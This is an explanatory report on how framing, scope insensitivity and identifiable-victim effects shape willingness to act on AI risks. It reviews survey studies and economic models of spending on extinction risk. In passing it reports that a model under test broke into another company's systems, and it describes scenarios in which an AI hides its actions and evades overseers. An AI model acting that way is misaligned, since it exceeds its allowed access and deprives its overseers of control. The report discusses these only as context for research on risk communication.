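# How the framing of large, abstract risks affects willingness to act on AI harms

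## The question: single cases, large numbers and AI harms

How people respond to a risk depends partly on how it is described. Psychologists and economists have studied this for decades with diseases, charities and oil spills. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given this research a new use, because the harms people attribute to AI or fear from it range from an injury to one person, which a journalist can report, to human extinction, which many specialists doubt will ever happen.

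Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in southern California, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, came to confide in it, and died by suicide seven months later. His parents sued the chatbot's maker, OpenAI, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*. OpenAI denies that the chatbot caused his death. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that is an expected toll of more than 800 million deaths. Many advocates suspect that Raine's story moves people more than Hubinger's forecast does, and that people who fear the forecast should therefore talk about harms more like his.

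### Why an AI catastrophe is hard to picture

Nobody has lived through an AI takeover. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compares it with nuclear war, which campaigners managed to make feel real to the public. When the television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack in 1983, its viewers already knew the photographs of Hiroshima, and many of them remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. The familiar pictures of AI come from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and Trippenbach and colleagues worry that these lead audiences to think of the danger as a film plot. The nearest real events are much smaller, such as an incident in July 2026 in which a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

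A future catastrophe also has no victims whom anyone can name. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, listed four ways in which a known victim differs from people who figure only as an expected number:

1. The public learns vivid details about the known victim: a face, a family, a rescue on live television.
2. The known victim will almost certainly die without help, whereas the expected deaths are only probable.
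3. The known victim makes up the whole of the group at risk. If 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, they are 120 out of millions of flyers; once the plane has crashed, they are 120 out of the 120 on board.
4. The known victim comes to notice after something has gone wrong, when people start to ask who is to blame.

An extinction forecast only partly fits this list. It lacks vivid detail, certainty and an event that has already happened, but it does concern an entire group, since everyone would die. Jenni and Loewenstein's own studies suggested that the share of the group at risk was the most important of the four factors. The fit is imperfect even here, because at Hubinger's figure each person's own chance of dying this way is somewhere above one in ten, far below the certainty facing a child trapped in a well. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat extinction as an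 ordinary statistical risk that differs only in the number of deaths.

There is also no established figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates ranging from 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to "much less likely than a nuclear holocaust", the view of the AI scientist Yann LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10% to 20% and calls all such numbers wild guesses. The estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raises a more basic objection in the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, which is that a scientific claim has to be one that somebody could disprove. A speaker who quotes a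 probability of extinction therefore has to defend the number first. Describing Raine's death avoids that problem, but its cause is still disputed. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

Finally, the danger might grow where outsiders cannot see it. In Scribner's scenarios, an AI system hides what it is doing and evades its overseers. AI may be hard to assess even when it hides nothing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that it was becoming harder to understand exactly how capable AI is. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people habitually underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI systems speed up the building of better ones seems unrealistic to them even if they follow each step.

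### Frames, victims and scope

In this report, a *frame* is a choice of which features of a harm to describe and how to present them, without changing the facts. Jenni and Loewenstein cite the best-known demonstration that framing affects choices, a 1981 study in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two treatments for a group whose lives were at risk. They described the same outcomes to some people as lives saved and to others as lives lost. Most of the people who read about lives lost chose the riskier treatment. Hubinger's estimate can likewise be stated as a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone or a chance below 90% that it does not.

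By this definition, Raine's death is a different harm from extinction, not a way of framing it. The facts are different, and the remedies very likely are too. Discussions of "framing AI risk" often treat two different changes as one. A speaker can keep the same harm but change how they present it, for example by telling the story of one person killed by an AI-designed nerve agent instead of giving the likely number of dead. A speaker can also switch from extinction to another harm, such as job losses or harm to children. An experiment on the first change is weak evidence about the second.

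*Willingness to pay* is the most a person says they would give up to obtain or prevent something. *Scope insensitivity* means valuing a large harm or benefit little more than a small one of the same kind, as when people offer about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. *Statistical victims* are people who will be harmed but are known beforehand only as a number. The *identified victim effect* is the claimed tendency to help a specific, known person more than unidentified people in equal need, though the classic donation experiments behind it have replicated poorly.

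Scope insensitivity and the identified victim effect can each occur without the other, though writers on AI risk tend to treat them as one phenomenon. The people who valued the birds had no particular bird to care about, but were still insensitive to the number of birds. A donor might care especially about the child in the newspaper and still give ten times as much to save a thousand strangers as to save a hundred.

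### Believing, ranking, supporting and acting

A message about a risk can "work" in any of four ways. It can lead people to believe the risk is real, rank it higher among the problems they care about, support a policy against it, or act by paying money, voting differently or, if they are legislators, passing a law. The second effect is a rise in *salience*, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think about, as distinct from what they believe about it.

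The four outcomes do not always occur together, and with AI in 2025 they did not. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on several polls, report that around 60% of the public said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But when one of those polls asked people in five countries about important problems in general, they placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Broad majorities favoured strong regulation, but no mass movement appeared. The first outcome is itself complicated, because the same paper cites research in which the public judged catastrophic AI risks unlikely. People can worry about something they do not expect to happen, so a poll on concern does not quite measure belief.

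Trippenbach and colleagues care most about salience, or how highly the public ranks an issue. They draw on an argument from political science that when an issue ranks low, organised interests and officials largely settle the policy, whatever people tell pollsters they would support. On that view, raising support for AI regulation from 70% to 75% may achieve nothing, while moving AI up the public's list of problems may achieve a good deal. They describe 2025, however. By September 2026, when Hubinger made his estimate, Scribner was writing that warnings of this kind were breaking into the mainstream, so anyone using the older figures should check them against newer ones.

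### How the idea reached the AI debate

In a 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between an individual life and a statistical life. He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and he predicted that strangers would swamp the post office with small donations. He then imagined a report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and slightly more people will die of preventable causes. He expected few people to weep over that report or write a cheque.

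Schelling does not seem to have meant the passage as a complaint about human irrationality, though readers often take it as one. The economist Robert Frank, quoted by Econlib, recalls Schelling insisting that it was not economically irrational for a community to spend millions to reach a trapped miner but refuse $200,000 for a guardrail that would save one life a year. Schelling's reason was that abandoning a known person in distress is different from running a small risk on the road. Jenni and Loewenstein cite one philosopher who thinks such rescues defy economic sense and another who thinks it immoral not to attempt them.

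The idea reached AI circles through a short blog post, *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He was already writing about the dangers of advanced AI, and many of the people who later worked on those dangers read his posts. *Scope Insensitivity* never mentions AI. It opens with the survey about birds and collects similar results on lakes, wilderness and human lives. Its explanation is that people respond to a single mental image, such as an exhausted bird in black oil, whatever the number. It advises people deciding what to give to reason from the numbers instead of relying on their grief for the bird.

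Yudkowsky made the link to human extinction the following year in a chapter titled *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He observes that extinction seems to put people into a different mode of thinking. People who would never hurt a child, he writes, hear of an existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future) and say that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive. The passage bases this observation on conversations and cites no experiment, but it contains an early hint of the later view that talking about extinction fails to have the intended effect.

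### The common advice as a hypothesis

Neither text tells a speaker to use stories. That advice reverses Yudkowsky's moral: if listeners will not correct for their own insensitivity to numbers, speakers should describe a single victim, such as the bird. Tabi Ward and her collaborators give this advice about AI in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a forum post on their experiment with 1,794 people. Stories about one victim raised concern more than statistics did, but the experiment did not measure action. They also concede that existential risks pose a particular difficulty, since the victims do not exist yet.

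Trippenbach and colleagues go further and recommend that appeals to the general public discuss jobs and children instead of extinction. As part of their case, they note that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through three years of prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press covered Raine's death. But searches indicate attention, which is not one of the four outcomes.

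Not all campaigners follow this advice. *Talking to friends and the public*, by the campaign group ControlAI, suggests beginning with what AI can already do, moving to near-term worries, and only then introducing longer-term risks, so that the familiar harms lead into the larger ones rather than replace them. *How to discuss AI Risks*, from the Center for AI Safety, also recommends using real incidents, but prefers the plain words "human extinction" to the jargon of "existential risk". *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, by Nate Soares, rejects the advice altogether. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2007 post and now also supports talking about extinction directly. Soares argues that listeners notice when a speaker is hiding the real worry, that elected officials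 have responded better to frank talk of superintelligence than to talk of deepfakes, and that there may be no time to introduce the subject gradually. He also objects that the measures that would stop deepfakes are not the ones that would stop companies from building superintelligence.

The common advice is best treated as a hypothesis that people become more willing to act on AI risks when they hear about one person, or about a harm close to their own lives, than when they hear about the possible deaths of billions. For advocates to rely on it, three things have to be true. A story has to motivate people more than a number when both describe the same harm. Near-term harms have to motivate people more than extinction does. And the resulting willingness to act has to extend to catastrophic risk, not just to the near-term harm that the speaker chose to talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues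 expect that it will, because they think the public will demand broader measures once AI is a salient issue, but Soares expects that it will not. Most of the practical disagreement is about this third condition, which experiments test least.

### What kinds of evidence bear on it

Theories of valuation come first, because judging whether people are insensitive to scale requires a standard for how sensitive they ought to be. These theories don't describe how people actually respond to scale. Willingness-to-pay surveys provide some evidence of this, since researchers vary the size of a harm and measure how much the sums people say they would pay change. But the sums are hypothetical, and respondents may be expressing an attitude more than naming a price. Donation experiments use real money and randomly assign people to a story or a statistic, so a difference between the groups can be attributed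 to what they were shown. However, the amounts are small and the victims usually exist already, which limits what the results imply for a future disaster.

Experiments on AI messages study AI directly and can identify causes, but most measure what people think minutes after reading a paragraph, which doesn't show whether any effect lasts or leads to action. In message rankings, people pick the most compelling of several statements. The results show which statement people prefer when they see the options together, not how hearing one alone would affect them. Polls can track belief, salience and support over time, so they can detect a shift like the one in 2026, but they cannot by themselves show what caused it.

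The few studies of legislators and officials matter more than their number suggests, because these people, unlike ordinary citizens, write laws. But politicians are hard to recruit, and those who answer a researcher's email may not be typical. The record of AI laws is the only evidence in which the outcome is legislation itself. However, the effect of a named victim is harder to separate from other influences in this record than in the experiments. A death that leads to a law also differs from a forecast that does not in many other ways, including how much the remedy costs and who lobbies against it.

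## How much concern should grow with scale, and why it may not

The simplest standard is that ten times the harm deserves ten times the concern. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, defend this standard for most lifesaving decisions with the phrase "a life is a life". They hold that saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100, no matter how many others remain in danger.

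### Measuring the response

Let V(n) be the value a person places on preventing a harm to n victims. Under the proportional standard, V(n) = a·n, where a is the value of protecting one victim. Researchers often use a more flexible form:

V(n) = a·n^b

The exponent b is the *elasticity*, the percentage change in stated value for a one per cent change in scale. When b is 1, stated value grows in proportion to the number of victims, and when b is 0, it stays the same however many victims there are.

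Suppose someone would pay $10 to prevent a harm to 100 people and $20 to prevent the same harm to 1,000. The number of victims has grown tenfold and the payment has doubled, so 10^b = 2 and b = ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.30. The payment per victim has dropped from ten cents to two. Each further tenfold increase doubles the payment, to $40 for 10,000 people and $80 for 100,000. If this pattern held at every scale, the person would pay slightly less than 1,000 times as much to prevent the deaths of all 8.3 billion people alive as to prevent a single death.

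A single elasticity may not fully describe how concern changes with scale. A person who pays $20 whether there is one victim or a million has an elasticity of 0 over that range, but still cares about the problem, because they would pay nothing if there were no victims. A study that compares only two sizes cannot show whether the elasticity is the same at other sizes.

### When a weak response makes sense

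An elasticity below 1 need not be a mistake. A commenter on *Scope Insensitivity* questioned whether being willing to spend $100 to save ten swans meant spending $1,000 to save a hundred. Donors have limited budgets, so the tenth $100 has to come from something they need more than whatever the first $100 would have bought. The commenter also suggested that people think about their fair share of a joint effort. If a larger disaster attracts more donors, each donor's share can stay the same.

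For some goods, later units are worth less. Saving the last few hundred birds of a species may keep it from dying out, while saving a few hundred more of a common species changes little. Donors may also doubt that a larger programme would work. If they think a charity could rescue 100 people but would probably fail to rescue 100,000, the number they expect it to save rises more slowly than the number it promises. And some people give to feel that they have done their part, a feeling they get in full from the first gift.

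Most of these reasons concern people spending their own money. They apply less well to someone deciding how a government should divide a fixed sum between two programmes that are equally likely to succeed. A low elasticity in a survey about personal payments is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than one in a choice between public programmes.

### Images, satisfaction and numbness

Psychologists have offered several explanations that do involve a mistake, or at least a response the person might not endorse on reflection. Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade proposed *judgment by prototype*, in which people turn their reaction to one typical victim into a sum of money. This is the idea behind Yudkowsky's exhausted bird. If it is right, replacing the bird with a seal should change the sum far more than multiplying the number of birds by ten.

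Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested instead that people who offer money for a good cause are buying moral satisfaction. A $20 gift may feel about as good whether it helps to clean one river or ten. If they are right, the amount people offer should depend on how satisfying the cause is to support. People should also be less insensitive to scale when they judge a programme that costs them nothing and earns them no credit. Judgment by prototype gives no reason to expect that difference.

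A third account, *psychic numbing*, is that feeling per life weakens as the number of lives at stake grows. Paul Slovic applied it to genocide in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), arguing that death tolls of any size fail to produce feeling and so fail to motivate action. Because moral feelings are unreliable, he wanted to rely more on moral argument and international law, through institutions that would oblige governments to respond. Advocates who cite Slovic in favour of telling stories may overlook this recommendation.

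Slovic and his co-authors based their version of numbing on the psychology of perception. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that people notice an increase in a stimulus only when it reaches a fixed percentage, so they may miss a candle in a bright room that they would easily notice in a dark one. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe a study in which people's impressions of the size of wars followed the power form above, with an exponent of 0.32. At that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. When the researchers presented the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99. If that result generalizes, reframing the numbers can remove nearly all of the numbing without telling a victim's story.

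A curve with an exponent of 0.32 also implies that the value of a rescue depends on how many other people are in danger. Reducing a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 would be worth about 18 times as much as reducing it from 99,000 to 98,000, though each saves 1,000 people. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this prediction in three experiments, two of them about Rwandan refugees who had fled to Zaire in 1994.

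In one experiment, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would go to a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000 refugees. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated its benefit at an average of 6.46 for the small camp and 4.54 for the large one. They chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% of the time when it was large. The researchers left out students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in the small camp. In another experiment, 54 students compared road and job programmes with plans to save 4,500 refugees, and they too favoured the refugee plans more when the camp was small.

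In the remaining experiment, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. About two-thirds required more lives saved for diseases that killed more people. Their median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students then compared three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save stated, most ranked them by the number saved and only 16% by the proportion saved.

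In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated the two refugee experiments with a total of 4,799 people. The plane result held both times. The result of the comparison with other programmes reversed in all three attempts, with people preferring to save 4,500 refugees from the larger camp. So the proportion saved influences judgments, but the direction of the effect depends on how researchers ask the question. These experiments also hold the number saved constant and vary the number in danger, so their evidence about b is indirect.

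Thinking in proportions could help or hurt a message about extinction. Preventing extinction would save 100% of people, but a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point may seem too small to matter. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* lists that impression among several possible reasons for weaker compassion towards groups, along with the difficulty of taking a group's perspective. The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne suggest another explanation, that people who expect a request to help many victims suppress their feelings in advance to avoid being overwhelmed. If they are right, numbing should shrink when the audience knows that no request is coming, whereas it should stay the same if people simply have a limited capacity to feel.

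### Feeling, calculating and comparing

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, argued that people judge value either by feeling or by calculation. When they rely on feeling, they respond to whether there is a victim but hardly to the number of victims, whereas their response is much closer to proportional when they calculate. In one experiment, students stated the most they would donate to save pandas. For a single panda, students who saw its picture offered $19.49 on average, while those who saw a dot instead offered $11.67. Students who saw pictures of four pandas offered $18.95, so the elasticity with pictures was about zero.

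In the power form, the picture raised a and lowered b. Suppose a plain message brings in $10 for one victim and has an elasticity of 0.30, while a vivid one brings in $20 however many victims there are. The vivid message brings in more up to about ten victims, and the plain message brings in more after that. These numbers are invented, and the real curves could cross at any number of victims, including one too large to matter in practice. But a speaker who infers from a result about one panda that vividness will help with eight billion people is assuming that the curves do not cross below that number.

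The evidence for the two modes is modest. Gilad Feldman and a co-author repeated another of the experiments in 2021, according to the entry *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* in FORRT's catalogue of replications. They confirmed that the monetary value of a reward mattered less when the reward was music books than when it was cash, but the effect was small, and the catalogue classes the outcome as mixed. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* gives a related account, in which people can use their feelings to rank options but not to judge how far apart they are. Someone relying on feeling could then tell that a larger disaster is worse than a smaller one without sensing that it is a hundred times worse.

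People may also ignore a number because they have nothing to compare it with. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, found that people judged the giver of a $45 scarf to be more generous than the giver of a $55 coat. They also preferred a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware to a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. Both preferences reversed when people saw the two options together. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein call this *joint evaluation*, as opposed to *separate evaluation*, in which people judge one option at a time. They attribute the reversals to features that are hard to judge in isolation. For example, most people know that a broken plate is bad, but not whether 31 pieces is a lot.

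Voters usually hear of an AI risk by itself, so they evaluate it separately. If a lack of comparison is the main problem, setting the risk beside a familiar one should make people more sensitive to its size, even if their feelings about it are no stronger. The ranking task in the disease experiment fits this prediction, but it also drew attention to the number of lives saved, which could have had the same effect.

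### Probability as a second scale

People can misjudge a risk's probability as well as its size. The expected loss is probability multiplied by size, so a tenfold rise in either should matter equally.

The refugee study offers a small test of how people respond to probability. In half of the scenarios, the water system had only a 60% chance of working. That lowered the expected number of lives saved by 40%, but the average benefit rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33, and the share of decisions to send the plane fell only from 78% to 74%. The drop in ratings is strikingly small, though it does not yield an elasticity because a rating scale does not measure value the way dollars do.

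Hsee and Rottenstreich suggest that the mechanism that makes people less sensitive to size may also distort how they respond to probability. People would then react strongly to a change from no chance to some chance, but much less to a change from 1% to 10%. Listeners who picture extinction vividly might react about equally to Hubinger's estimate and to one a tenth as large, so a speaker would gain little by arguing for the higher number. Other listeners may treat a small chance as no chance, and describing the size of the disaster will not affect them until they stop doing so.

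People also disagree about which lives to count. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people alive and prevent all later generations from existing. If those generations count, the loss is far greater than the deaths alone, and concern should jump when a catastrophe leaves no survivors. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, observe that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They therefore make their case for government spending without relying on that premise.

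### What a small cut in one's own risk is worth

The alternative starts with how much people value their own safety. Economists ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or observe what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. If the average person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that total the *value of a statistical life*, and US agencies use figures of about this size when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

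This method supports the proportional standard even if people care only about themselves. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills 83 million people at random, one in every hundred alive, gives each person a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and avoiding that risk is worth $1,000 to them. If the disaster would kill everyone, each person's risk is 1 in 100, and avoiding it is worth $100,000 at the same rate. The value each person places on avoiding the disaster therefore rises in proportion to the number of deaths, at least until it exceeds what they can pay.

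The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins from the same $100,000, which is more than the annual GDP per person of the United States, about $85,000. Whether it is worth spending that much depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's rough calculation multiplies three cautious inputs:

- The effectiveness of spending is 0.01, which means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level.
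- The risk of extinction from AI is 1%.
- The value of a life is 180 times one year's consumption per person, or $10 million divided by $56,000.

The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8%, so it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk.

Jones then builds a fuller model, in which the risk arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. If the risk is 1%, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. It is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if the risk is 2%. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises spending by less than half, an elasticity of about 0.55. The planner in the model takes the risk entirely seriously and makes no psychological error. The response is less than proportional because each extra dollar means giving up more valuable consumption and buys less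 additional safety.

The results depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. It is also zero when the risk is set to 0.1% and the other assumptions are unchanged. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but he concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. He told Gilson (2026) that he cannot say exactly what the right number is.

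The value of a life is another weak point, because economists usually measure it from risks of around 1 in 10,000 and Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic objection that calculations like this one assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to do so. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and find that even at a risk of about 1% it would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction. This agreement is some reassurance that the answer does not depend on the details of Jones's model, but both models assume the size of the risk.

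Shulman and Thornley apply the standard test for US government programmes to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Starting mainly from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put an American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within a decade at about 1%. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. The arithmetic has four steps:

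1. At least five of every nine people alive would die in such a catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives saved.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

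The package passes the cost-benefit test comfortably, and would still break even if it lowered the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points. But the assumed reduction is a judgment call, as Shulman and Thornley more or less acknowledge. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like this one and to agree that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. The estimates of AI risk are also uncertain. Shulman and Thornley mention a survey of machine-learning researchers in which small changes in question wording produced implausibly large changes in the answers, so framing affects experts' probabilities as well as the public's reactions to them. Only up to $10 billion of the package would go to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. The analysis therefore supports spending to prevent catastrophes in general more than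 it supports any particular AI policy.

Neither calculation predicts what an individual will offer. Shulman and Thornley note that many people would benefit from a safer world, but few have a personal interest in working for one, because whoever does so bears much of the burden and receives a small part of the benefit. Someone who offers $20 to prevent human extinction may therefore value survival at more than $20. If all 330 million Americans gave $20 each, they would raise $6.6 billion, about two-thirds of what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI over ten years.

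## Surveys of what people would pay to prevent larger and smaller harms

*Contingent valuation* is a survey method for estimating what people would pay for something with no market price, such as protecting wildlife. Researchers describe a harm, a programme that would prevent it and a way of paying, usually a tax or higher prices. Some then ask for the most the respondent's household would pay. Others ask whether it would pay a specific amount, vary that amount between respondents, and estimate average willingness to pay from how the share who agree falls as the amount rises.

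In what economists call a *scope test*, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups and tell each group about a harm of a different size, leaving the rest of the questionnaire unchanged. If people care about scale, the group told about the larger harm should offer to pay more to prevent it. Each respondent sees only one size (separate evaluation), so nobody can raise an offer merely to look consistent. The economist Richard Carson reports in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that offers almost always rise with size when researchers ask the same person about several sizes.

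### The bird study

The best-known scope test concerns migratory waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls in May and June 1991 and published the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). They chose Atlanta because it lies outside the birds' migration route, so few respondents were likely to hunt or watch them. Nearly half of the respondents were in their twenties.

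Respondents read that a proposed federal rule would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for covers that would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, depending on the group. They also read what share this was of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the route.

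| Birds saved each year | Share of all birds, as worded | Average offer | Average with outliers kept | Average after trimming 10% from each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $162 | $47 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $127 | $63 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $134 | $62 |

The median offer was $25 in every group. The main averages rose from $80 to $88 while the number of birds rose a hundredfold, so the elasticity is ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02. If offers had risen in proportion to the number of birds, the third group would have offered an average of $8,000, which few households could have afforded. Each group had about 285 people, so chance differences between groups could have affected the result. A rough 95% interval for the elasticity, calculated from the spread of the answers, runs from −0.06 to 0.10.

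Those averages leave out 350 of the 1,205 respondents. Of these, 206 gave no number and 95 offered nothing in protest, for example because they thought the oil companies should pay. Another 18 offered implausibly large sums, in most cases more than a quarter of their income. Desvousges and colleagues classed the last 31 as outliers because their answers had too much influence on a statistical model. The cutoff was uneven, since they dropped 14 people who offered $1,000 to save 20,000 birds but kept someone who offered $1,550 to save 2,000. With the outliers back in, people offered less for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, an elasticity of −0.04. Trimming the answers raises it to 0.06. The averages depend a good deal on how outliers are treated, but either way the number of birds has very little effect on what people offer.

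The wording of the shares is a more serious problem. The first two versions differed tenfold in the number of birds, but their descriptions of the share lost differed only by the word "much". Someone who thought in proportions, as many people did in the refugee experiments, could reasonably have seen all three losses as trivial for the species. The design makes it impossible to tell whether respondents thought this way or failed to feel the difference between 2,000 deaths and 200,000.

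Some respondents may also have estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Many people did this when the researchers tested early drafts, so the team added a sentence in bold type to prevent it. Anyone who still answered that way would have offered the same sum whichever of the three groups they were in, because the ponds and the netting were the same. Some people in the trials also worried that children might fall into the ponds, so the researchers added that the ponds were in remote areas.

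### Exxon's interest in the result

Exxon paid for the bird study after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. That year, a US court ruled that the damages polluters owe should include the value people place on nature they never use, wherever this can be measured reliably. Contingent valuation was the obvious way to measure it, so Exxon stood to save a lot of money if the method proved unreliable. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that the method was neither valid nor reliable enough for this purpose.

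Members of the team give different impressions of Exxon's role. Kevin Boyle writes in the foreword to the 2010 edition that the team chose its lines of research without pressure or guidance from the company. William Desvousges, in his preface, recalls answering a request for proposals in which Exxon listed ideas it wanted studied, and he thanks three Exxon employees for guidance on all aspects of the research. But he says he expected the survey to pass such a simple test and was surprised by the result. Boyle had first worked for the government's lawyers, and joined Exxon's side when he and another economist agreed to swap.

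The funding is a good reason to examine the design closely, but it does not explain why three groups of shoppers gave nearly the same answers. The monograph includes the questionnaires and the results from several ways of analyzing the data, so critics could check both.

### Lakes and wilderness

The idea that people's answers to these surveys barely reflect scale predates the oil spill. At a workshop in 1984, Daniel Kahneman presented a telephone survey in which Toronto residents said how much extra tax they would pay to maintain fish stocks. He and Jack Knetsch later wrote that people offered only slightly more for all the lakes of Ontario than for those of Muskoka, a small part of the province. They never published a statistical test. Carson read the values off Kahneman's graph and found that the offer for all of Ontario was about 50% higher than the offer for Muskoka. How weak that response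 is depends on Muskoka's share of the province's fishing. If the share were a tenth, the elasticity of the offers with respect to the amount of fishing would be about 0.18.

The economist Peter Diamond and colleagues ran the wilderness survey as part of the same Exxon-sponsored research as the bird study. They asked separate groups what they would pay to protect one of three areas in the western United States from logging. The areas covered 0.7 million, 1.0 million and 1.3 million acres, and the offers did not differ significantly (p = 0.42). However, their test ignored the order of the sizes. When Carson and a co-author reanalysed the data with acreage as a number, offers rose significantly with size, and the data were consistent with offers rising in proportion to acreage. The largest area was less than twice the size of the smallest, so the survey provides little evidence about how people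 respond to much larger differences.

The same data allow a comparison over a wider range. People offered an average of $28.54 to protect Selway-Bitterroot, the largest of the three areas, and $78.90 to protect all 57 wilderness areas in the region. Selway-Bitterroot has about a tenth of the total acreage, so the elasticity is ln(78.90/28.54) / ln(10), or about 0.44. If people were counting areas instead of acres, the elasticity is 0.25. Either way, the amounts people offered clearly rose with scale, in a survey that critics often cite as an example of scope insensitivity.

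### Carson's review

Diamond and the economist Jerry Hausman wrote in 1994 that they knew of no quantitative tests of this kind besides Kahneman's and Exxon's. Carson replied with a list of 31 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different answers for different amounts of a good. The goods include old forests, cleaner drinking water and, closest to AI disasters, fewer deaths in car accidents. He conceded that the bird study is probably evidence of insensitivity, if a quick survey in a shopping mall is acceptable as a method.

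Carson had a stake in the argument too, as a leading designer of such surveys. Six of the 31 studies are his own, and in two others the original researchers had reported insensitivity. He lists only studies he considers successes, and he counts any difference significant at the 10% level. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, draw a less favourable tally from his review, with four of 22 studies finding no response to scope and two giving mixed results. Some of these researchers had helped to pioneer the method, but the exceptions still troubled them, and they ask what would become of the theory of gravity if one rock in five landed on the ceiling.

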